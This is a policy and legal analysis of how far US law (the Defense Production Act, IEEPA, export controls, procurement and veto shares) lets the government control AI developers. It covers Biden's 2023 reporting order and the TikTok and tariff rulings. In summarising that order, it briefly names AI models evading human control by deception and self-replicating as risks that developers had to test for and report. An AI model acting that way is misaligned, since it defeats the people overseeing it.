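# Emergency powers, procurement leverage and veto shares: how much control the US government already has over AI developers

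## The government's existing powers over companies, and what a veto share is

The United States government can put pressure on a private company without owning any of it. It can make the company fill government orders first, demand information, block dealings with foreigners, require a licence before a technology leaves the country, or buy from someone else. Most of these powers date from the Cold War. They apply to AI companies as much as to steelmakers, and in 2026 officials used or threatened to use most of them against AI developers.

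A veto share, or golden share, lets its holder block a specified set of company decisions, such as a sale or a move abroad, however little the share is worth. How much a veto share in an AI developer would add to the government's powers depends on how far its existing powers reach, what officials must establish before using them, and who can object. The broadest of these existing powers are in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

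### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) early in the Korean War and modelled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Its seven original titles let President Truman requisition property, fix wages and prices, force settlements in some labour disputes and control consumer credit, in addition to the powers that survive today (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Four titles ended in 1953, and Titles I, III and VII remain.

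All three depend on the phrase "national defense", which covers far more than the armed forces, so an official does not need a war to bring a new technology under the Act. The Congressional Research Service gives the current definition in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

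Title I contains the power to compel companies. The part used routinely is the priorities power, which lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before any other. An agency invokes it by marking a purchase order with a priority rating and a delivery date, which makes it a rated order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes this as queue-jumping. The government would get the same product from an AI developer as other customers do, but sooner.

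The same section of the Act goes further, letting the president require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract. Under the allocations power, he can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and set conditions on it. Officials used these broader powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still regards them as largely untested. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who says the allocations power has barely been used since Korea. Because the Act's broadest provisions have so little record of use, nobody can say with much confidence how a court would apply them to an AI model. The Pentagon brought that question to public attention in February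 2026.

The threshold for using Title I is low. The president has to deem the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which is close to a statement of opinion. Section 101(b) of the Act requires two harder findings, but only for orders that control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without real hardship in the civilian market. A single rated order to a single company does not need these findings, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as conditions on Title I generally.

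A House bill, H.R. 7688, would limit the president's use of the priorities power to dealing with a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

Title III lets the government expand the domestic supply of something the national defense needs by guaranteeing loans, lending, buying, promising to buy and subsidising. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. For purchases and subsidies under section 303, the president must personally sign a determination, Congress must be notified of the shortfall, and projects above $50 million need an act of Congress. But the president can waive the requirements for a determination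 and an act of Congress during a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair the national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents do this with some regularity. Biden did it in February 2023, and Trump did it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

Section 303 does not mention buying shares, but the Defense Department relied on it for its 2025 investment in the rare-earths miner MP Materials. Some members of Congress have asked what the legal basis was.

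Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, three of which are relevant here. One lets the president obtain information from any person as he thinks necessary to administer or enforce the Act. The Biden administration used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for such companies. In most cases, the government must keep the information it collects confidential.

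Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate on a defence problem with protection from antitrust law. Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Trump had signed a memo invoking them for munitions makers. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial policy, said the purpose was to let suppliers "essentially collude" on production bottlenecks.

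Section 721 authorizes the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary, to review deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, and it allows the president to block them. CFIUS can also review some smaller foreign investments in businesses that develop critical technologies. It has nothing to review if an AI developer is purely domestic and has only domestic investors.

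### Who exercises these powers

Congress gave almost all of these powers to the president by name, and presidents have delegated most of them. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, governs the delegation and divides the Title I powers by type of resource: food goes to the Agriculture Department, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation and water to Defense. Commerce gets everything else, including software and computing services. It authorises the Defense Department to place rated orders for Defense's own programmes, so a routine order doesn't have to go through the White House.

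The section 303 determination is an exception because the president cannot delegate it. For loans and guarantees, the head of an authorised agency can make the determination instead. The secretary of defense manages the fund that pays for Title III.

Coordination at the top has been weak. In 2009 Congress set up an interagency Defense Production Act (DPA) Committee and told the president to appoint an executive director. No president ever did, and in 2014 Congress dropped the requirement and limited the committee's annual report to Title I. H.R. 7688 would revive the post and have its holder build a dashboard of every agency DPA action. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to consider AI and other fields.

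### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force through 11 December 2026. Congress writes an end date into the Act and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, for periods ranging from a few weeks to six years. The latest renewals have been unusually irregular. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension carried it to 30 September 2026.

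The stopgap funding law for the new fiscal year then moved the DPA's expiry date again, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The change is in section 2004 of the bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The notice mentions surface transportation and veterans' programmes but not the DPA, so the extension is easy to miss.

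The DPA's future after 11 December is undecided. H.R. 7688 would extend it to 2031, and Representative Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed the same date. After the Thanksgiving recess, CBS News reported in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* that another stopgap funding bill looked inevitable and that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. That bill or another would have to include an extension of the DPA.

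Parts of the statute would survive a lapse. *Termination of chapter*, in the U.S. Code, exempts four sections. *Termination of Act*, in the Code's 2008 edition, numbers them 104, 707, 708 and 721. Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress approves them. Section 707 shields companies from damages claims when they obey a DPA order, section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 covers the review of foreign takeovers. The government's existing contracts and commitments would also continue.

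If the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed, the priorities power, the allocations power, Title III and the information power would all stop. These are nearly all the powers the government could use on an unwilling American AI developer. The review of foreign investors would continue. Congress can repair the gap afterwards, and Neenan and Nicastro note that it has often done so by backdating the renewal. In the most notable case, the Act expired in October 1990, and the law that renewed it in August 1991 took effect retroactively from the date of expiry. A company facing a DPA order during a lapse would therefore have a good argument for ignoring it, but would run the risk that Congress might backdate the renewal.

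### The limit the Supreme Court set in 1952

President Truman tried to take control of companies without relying on a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned steelworkers' strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

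The DPA, including its requisition title, was in force at the time, but Truman's lawyers did not rely on it. They told the Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered giving the president a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

Judges and lawyers now quote Justice Jackson's separate opinion more often than Black's. Jackson sorted presidential action by its relation to what Congress has done:

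- Where the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his authority is at its greatest, and a challenger has a hard case to make.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own constitutional powers to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on doctrine.
- Where the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him the matter exclusively.

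Jackson classed the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress, because Congress had set procedures for taking property and Truman had bypassed them.

The DPA's requisition title ended on 30 June 1953, a year after the judgment, and Congress has never restored it, so a president could not use the DPA to take over an AI company outright. He would need some other statute, or he would be in roughly Truman's legal position. An old clause on plants that refuse military orders survives in the US Code, but it was written for the delivery of physical goods to the armed forces. Under Jackson's test, disputes over anything short of seizure depend on the wording of the statutes. The president acts with Congress's authority if the DPA covers his order, and may well be acting against its will if not. Most of the legal disputes over AI developers take this form.

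### Emergency economic powers, export controls and purchasing

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Supreme Court showed the limits of the act's broad wording in 2026, when it struck down the core of the emergency tariffs.

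Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a listed technology goes to foreigners, including foreign nationals who receive it inside the United States. Commerce can also issue an export-control order to notify a particular company that a named item now needs a licence. Such an order requires no declared emergency, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

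Procurement leverage is the influence the government has as a customer, because it can choose whether to buy and on what conditions. Its harshest form is the supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from government work and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their government work. Ordinary purchasing decisions don't require this finding, and a company that doesn't need federal money can reject the government's terms.

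All of these, like the DPA, can work without anyone invoking them. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the mere availability of a power is sometimes leverage enough. A latent power, which the state holds but has not used, can change a company's behaviour while leaving very little written record.

### What a veto share is

An ordinary minority stake gives its holder votes in proportion to its size. If the government owned 10 million of a company's 100 million voting shares and every other shareholder wanted to sell the company, the government would lose the vote 90% to 10% and receive a tenth of the sale price.

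A veto share lets its holder block certain company decisions, however few shares the holder owns. The company's charter creates a special class of stock, often a single share, and lists the decisions that require the holder's written consent. These might include a merger, a change of headquarters, the closure of a plant or the sale of a key asset. British governments made veto shares well known during the privatisations of the 1980s, when they kept special shares with a face value of one pound in companies such as Rolls-Royce. The Trump administration obtained a veto share in US Steel in 2025.

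The holder of a veto share has almost no money at stake, so it loses almost nothing by refusing a decision, even when the refusal costs the other shareholders a great deal. The holder can block the listed decisions but cannot order the company to build, sell or hand over anything, as the government can under Title I of the DPA. The difference is smaller when the list is long, because a holder who can refuse every budget can bargain over what goes into it.

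American law already treats this sort of right as a form of control when a foreigner holds it. Section 721 defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether exercised or not exercised", and the CFIUS regulations list a "special share" among the ways to hold that power. H.R. 7688, by contrast, would limit the size of the government's stake, barring it from using the DPA to build up a holding of 15 percent or more of a company's equity. A single golden share is far too small for that cap to apply, but the bill's requirements to report DPA shareholdings and sell them as soon as commercially feasible presumably would.

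A veto share differs from the emergency powers mainly in when it can be used. Officials who use the DPA or IEEPA must make a finding each time, even if it has little support. Once a company has issued a veto share, the holder can refuse consent on any listed matter at any time, without making a finding or declaration.

### Five yardsticks

The powers differ in so many ways that a loose comparison tends to favour whichever one the writer has in mind. Asking the same five questions about every case makes the comparison fairer.

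1. What does the power reach? The priorities power governs the order in which a company serves its customers. Section 721 applies to a deal with a foreign party. A veto share covers the decisions on its list and no others.
2. What finding does it need? This ranges from the president's view that an order is "necessary or appropriate" to a declared emergency with a foreign source. For a veto share the answer is none.
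3. How fast does it work? Truman's order took effect overnight. Under Commerce's rules a company normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the rating.
4. Who can review it? A company under a Title I order can comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant within days. Other decisions never come before a judge, or come too late to matter.
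5. Does the public learn of it? Trump signed the munitions memo on 11 June 2026 and it became public on 16 June, when even Cadenazzi, who had pushed for it for nine months, was surprised to see the news break. A rated order is a marking on a purchase contract and may never become public at all.

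## The 2023 order requiring AI developers to report under the Defense Production Act

On 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but only to demand information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, his order on AI policy, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the most capable AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

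### Who had to report, and on what

The order's text (Federal Register, 2023) covers any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, works across many kinds of task and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if the developer adds safeguards to the version it sells.

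The reports had to cover four subjects:

- Training: any current or planned work on such a model, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and how the company guarded them. The weights are the learned parameters, and whoever has a copy can run the model.
- Red-team results: what happened when testers deliberately tried to find dangerous behaviour, and what the company did about it.
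- Computing clusters: where each large cluster was and how much computing power it had. This applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report results only from tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

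### The computing thresholds

The order left Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until Commerce did so, the order applied temporary conditions based on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate beforehand. They covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

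A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six come from running the model forwards on the text, and four come from working backwards to correct the parameters.

- Below the line: 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold.
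- Above the line: 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A biological model with 20 billion parameters would cross its own lower line after about 1 trillion tokens.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that shared one datacenter and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is 100,000 chips if each can do 10^15 operations per second. At maximum speed, such a cluster would complete a reportable training run of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about 29 days.

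### Why the order used Title VII

Section 4.2 of the order cites the DPA without naming a title. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that the order relied mainly on section 705, the Title VII power to collect information. Commerce confirmed this two months later.

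Section 705 lets the president require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. In 2003 Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

Title I would have been the wrong tool, because Biden was not trying to buy anything. LawAI does describe how a government could stretch Title I into a licensing system, by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions or by ordering those that did not to prioritize other work. LawAI calls this use unprecedentedly aggressive and considers it unlikely.

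Two other subsections of 4.2 covered foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies, including to train large models. In his message to Congress, Biden based these subsections on a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. He did not need an emergency to require reports from American developers under the Defense Production Act.

Besides the $10,000 fine, wilful refusal to comply with section 705 can bring up to a year in prison, and a court can punish anyone who defies its order to obey a subpoena. Under the section's text, the power lasts for two years after the Act lapses, but the Act's termination clause does not list section 705 among the parts that survive. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a lapse had ended its duty to answer.

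### From a one-off survey to a proposed rule

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) reported that the companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told him the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

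On 11 September 2024, Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would have to email Commerce if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. Commerce would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

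The proposal raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share one datacenter. It moved biological models to a separate survey. It also let Commerce ask for "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks, so its questions were not limited to a fixed list.

Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold. The paperwork would take an estimated 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. This was a light burden for a few rich companies, and the dispute was mostly about what the precedent would allow later.

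### Whether a survey power can support permanent oversight

By 26 January 2024, before the first deadline, the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the reporting mandate, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The administration answered that AI's threat to national security justified using the Defense Production Act. In March, the opening statement at a House hearing included the objections that Congress had not authorised such regulation and that the order "invokes the emergency powers" of the Act. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House oversight committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

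The objection about emergency powers is weak, because section 705 does not require an emergency. Critics also objected that the Act is about production, not restriction, but a reporting requirement restricts developers very little. LawAI calls both objections "legally dubious".

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made a better case for the critics. She argued that the president can use the information power only to enforce or administer the Act, which is meant to secure the goods and services the country's defence needs. AI was not in short supply, and reports on model weights and test results looked to her more like groundwork for future regulation than a way of securing supplies. She relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court held that an order under a broadly worded purchasing statute still needs a clear connection, or "nexus", to that statute's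 purposes. She also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read vague wording as granting vast economic or political power.

Some of her evidence doesn't bear on section 4.2(a). The passages she quotes about bias, fraud, labelling and lost jobs come from other parts of the order, while section 4.2(a) gives its purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. The version of the order she considers lawful is also fairly close to Biden's. It would require developers to test whether their models can counter an adversary's cyberattacks, and she expects courts would defer to an order requiring developers to disclose security vulnerabilities because of foreign threats.

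Commerce explained the connection to defence at length in its proposal. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many American companies can produce advanced models and whether to encourage more companies to do so. It also needs the safety and security results, because an unreliable or easily hacked model is no use to the armed forces. This argument is reasonable, but officials did not always stick to it. Buchanan spoke about releases to the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, used the language of product regulation when it announced that the reports would help ensure the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

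The defenders had precedent for surveys. Commerce has long used section 705 to question defence-related industries, and it surveyed the AI sector in 1994. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argued that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". But LawAI concedes that past surveys each covered a single point in time, while section 4.2 demanded reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. It also notes that in 1992 the first President Bush objected to peacetime use of section 705 as an inappropriate intrusion into the lives of business owners and workers.

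The statute is unclear on whether the government can require reports indefinitely. The power to require reports "and the keeping of such records" suggests that it can. But section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before starting it, and to check that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. A quarterly duty with an open list of questions fits those requirements poorly. A single survey of AI developers was probably lawful, but it is less certain that a permanent reporting duty was. No court ruled on either before the order ended.

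The argument has continued since the order ended. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the Act, and see its power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a developer to disclose a model to the government does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act. Biden's order only required developers to report facts about their models, so they did not have to hand over the models themselves.

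### Revocation, and what it left behind

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders. The quarterly reporting rule that Executive Order 14110 had called for never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the revocation.

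But Commerce could still send AI developers another survey without a new statute, because Congress had not amended section 705 and Trump left in place Obama's 2012 order delegating the authority to Commerce. The information power became latent again, and the administration's 2026 testing programme relied on developers to volunteer. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's use of the DPA made it harder for a company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, which mattered when the Pentagon threatened compulsion under Title I in 2026.

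### The order on the five yardsticks

The order only required companies to report information. Section 4.2 gave officials no way to stop or delay a training run, even if what they read about it alarmed them. The order needed no finding beyond a statement that the reports served the purposes of the Act.

Commerce sent developers its survey reasonably quickly, 88 days after Biden signed the order, but regular reporting was still only a proposal almost 15 months after he signed it. A developer could have challenged the demand for information in court, or refused to comply and defended itself there.

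Anyone could read the order and comment on the proposed rule, but Commerce released almost no information about the survey when it went out. About six months later, LawAI had to rely on the department's social media posts to work out when reporting had begun. An official who wilfully leaks a company's confidential answers can go to prison.

A government that owned shares in an AI developer could get much of the same information by contract. Investors in private American companies routinely negotiate for regular accounts, budgets and a right to inspect the books, and some get a non-voting observer on the board. A contract could add advance notice of large training runs and copies of red-team results. The government would not have to connect its questions to the DPA, and its right to the information would remain in force even if a new president ignored it. But such a contract would bind only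 the companies that signed it, whereas Section 4.2 applied to every American developer above the threshold. The remedy for a breach is a civil lawsuit, and investors' information rights commonly end when a company lists on the stock market.

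## Emergency economic powers: the TikTok orders and the 2026 tariff judgment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president ban private transactions, but only those in which a foreign party has an interest. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions, freezing foreigners' American assets and banning Americans from doing business with them. Trump tried to use it more broadly in 2020, to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and in 2025, to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. Courts blocked both attempts, and their reasons are a fairly good guide to how a president could use the act against an AI developer.

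### From emergency to order

By 1977, the Trading with the Enemy Act covered peacetime emergencies as well as wars. That year, Congress limited the act to wartime and moved the peacetime powers into a new law, IEEPA.

Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), the president must declare an emergency over a foreign threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy before using the act's powers. He can use them only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. He is supposed to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". He must report to it immediately on what he is doing and why, and again at least every six months.

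The president can then investigate, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property, including its ownership, use and export, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it. He can also freeze the property while officials investigate. Because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, it isn't a general power over American business. The president can't use it to stop one American company from renting a datacentre to another if no foreigner has an interest in the deal, but he can if the tenant is Canadian, provided he is dealing with the declared threat.

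The president can stop a foreign owner from using or selling an asset, but he can confiscate it only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked, and only if he decides the owner took part or helped.

Violating an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act carries much heavier penalties than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine for withholding information. The civil penalty can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company that obeys an order is protected from lawsuits for doing so, so it can break a contract with a foreign customer to comply without paying damages.

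Congress also exempted some dealings from the president's control. He cannot regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Other exceptions protect travel and most humanitarian donations. Congress added the exception for information in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994. This exception bars both direct and indirect regulation, but it does not protect exports that the government already controls for reasons of national security, nonproliferation or counter-terrorism, or material covered by the espionage laws.

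### The orders against TikTok

On 15 May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications technology, without naming a country or a product. On 6 August 2020 he used that declaration against TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. He said China could use the app's data to track federal employees and blackmail people, and the app itself for censorship and disinformation. He gave the commerce secretary 45 days to list the prohibited dealings. On 14 August he separately ordered ByteDance, under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, to give up TikTok's American business.

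Commerce published its list on 18 September. App stores had to stop distributing and updating TikTok from 27 September. From 12 November, companies could no longer host the app, deliver its content, carry its traffic under contract or use its code in the United States. The bans applied to businesses that dealt with TikTok, not to its users.

Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, suspended the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. In *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al*, Nichols (2020) concluded that the ban probably exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA. The government argued that it had prohibited only transactions between businesses, not people's videos. Nichols answered that Congress had also barred indirect regulation, and that the purpose of the bans was to reduce the number of American users to zero. Much of what those users shared was film, photography,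 art or news, all of which the act lists as examples of exempt material.

The government also relied on an older case in which a trader in Cuban posters unsuccessfully challenged travel restrictions that made his business harder. Nichols thought those restrictions had only a tangential connection to the posters, whereas TikTok exists mainly to carry protected material. He also did not accept that the espionage laws took TikTok outside the exception. As Axios reported in *Unsealed opinion* (2020), he found it "not plausible" that the Espionage Act covered users' films, photos, art or even personal information.

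Courts also blocked the bans due in November. Three people who made money from TikTok videos sued, and Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the bans on 30 October in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). She found the short videos "expressive and informative" and comparable to the items on the act's list, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). Nichols blocked the same bans in December, adding that officials had failed to consider "obvious alternatives", as JURIST reported in *Federal judge blocks Trump administration TikTok ban* (2020).

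Beetlestone also had to decide whether a court could hear the case. Both sides accepted that nobody could challenge the president's order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use against federal agencies, because the president is not an agency. But Commerce is an agency, and only its list had any practical effect, so she could review the list. When a president needs an agency to work out the details of an IEEPA order, the company can therefore challenge the agency's action.

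Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, called Beetlestone's injunction extraordinary because it blocked a president's use of national security emergency powers. The government had warned that such rulings would create a zone where IEEPA did not apply. That complaint has some merit, because much of the government's concern was about the data TikTok collected, yet the judges blocked the restrictions because the app also carried videos. Still, they were applying an exemption that Congress had deliberately made broad.

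These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court had ruled on it. Congress later passed a law aimed at foreign-controlled apps, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The exception in IEEPA limits the president but doesn't prevent Congress from going further. The First Amendment provides a protection separate from IEEPA, and a court relied on it to block a similar order against the messaging app WeChat, as Goldman notes in *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*.

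### Why the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and responded to both with tariffs. The tariffs included 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs.

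The government's argument depended on two words. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff is one way of regulating imports. Chief Justice Roberts gave the majority's reasons for rejecting this:

- IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates the power to set them, it does so explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum rate or a time limit.
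- The government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.
- The same phrase in IEEPA covers exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On the government's reading, part of the act would be unconstitutional.
- The other powers in the list let the president control or forbid dealings. None lets him raise money.

Justice Kagan made the last point by counting the actions the act allows. Its nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine into 99 possible actions, and the 98 not in dispute have nothing to do with revenue.

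Three of the six justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which demands clear words from Congress and which Mehra had suggested using against Biden's reporting order. Roberts compared the tariffs to a plan the Court had rejected in 2023, Biden's attempt to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a different emergency law. He saw no reason to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, or to exempt tariffs because they affect foreign affairs. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

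Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that presidents had long used tariffs to regulate imports, so Congress had been clear enough, and that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. So a company fighting an IEEPA order can't count on a majority to apply the doctrine. The doctrine might be more useful against a purely domestic order under the Defense Production Act, where Kavanaugh's objection about foreign affairs would carry less weight.

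The judgment left the blocking powers intact. Roberts declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, but he gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. Kagan said the act would also allow import quotas and quarantines. Kavanaugh objected that a president could now block every import from China but couldn't charge a $1 tariff on any of them. The majority replied that taxing differs in kind from the act's other powers, however mild the tax. That is a sound reading of the statute, but it leaves companies exposed to bans, which can do far more damage than a tax.

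The Court also left the emergency declarations in place. The government argued that judges can't review them, and the majority didn't need to settle that question to decide the case. Trump responded to the ruling by dropping his tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba while keeping the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

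### How the act would apply to an AI developer

Suppose an American AI developer has its offices and datacentres in the United States. A foreign government's investment fund owns 5% of its shares, a third of its revenue comes from customers abroad, and some of its researchers are foreign citizens. The president declares an emergency over foreign powers' theft and misuse of advanced AI. No court has decided a case like this, so any answer has to rely on the statute's text and the rulings on the TikTok orders and the tariffs.

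The investor is the easiest target because the fund's shares are foreign property. The president could stop the fund from voting them, selling them, buying more or collecting dividends, but he couldn't transfer them to the US government unless the conditions for confiscation were met. It is much less clear that he could use a 5% stake to control the whole company. "Any interest" is very broad, but a shareholder normally owns shares in a company, not its servers or models. TikTok was different because ByteDance owned it outright.

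Foreign customers have an interest in their contracts and payments, so the president could try to ban sales to one foreign country or all of them. The developer would reply that the exception for information protects the text and images its model supplies. The TikTok rulings support that argument for an ordinary chatbot. The government could answer that the exception is meant for works people exchange, like films and books, and that writing software to order is a service. The government's argument would be stronger for a model that finds and exploits security flaws than for one that answers history questions.

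The developer would have more trouble defending exports of the model weights. Weights are literally information, but they work more like a machine than a publication. The exception also would not protect them if they were already under certain export controls. The government may not need IEEPA to restrict these exports, as Commerce showed in June 2026 with its export-control order on Anthropic's Claude.

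Foreign employees have an interest in their salaries and share options, so the act, as worded, would let the president forbid the company to pay citizens of a listed country, even those living in California. These employees could raise constitutional objections. The act's exceptions would protect their ordinary travel and personal conversations, but access to a valuable model is harder to describe as personal communication.

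Emergency economic powers don't cover a purely domestic release. If a developer offers a model only to American customers, from American servers, no foreigner has an interest in the sale, and the risk that the model will malfunction or help American criminals isn't a foreign threat. However, a developer that can't tell which customers are foreign might have to delay a domestic launch to obey a ban on foreign access. Publishing the weights online wouldn't be a purely domestic release, because it would make them available worldwide, although the developer could again claim the exception for information.

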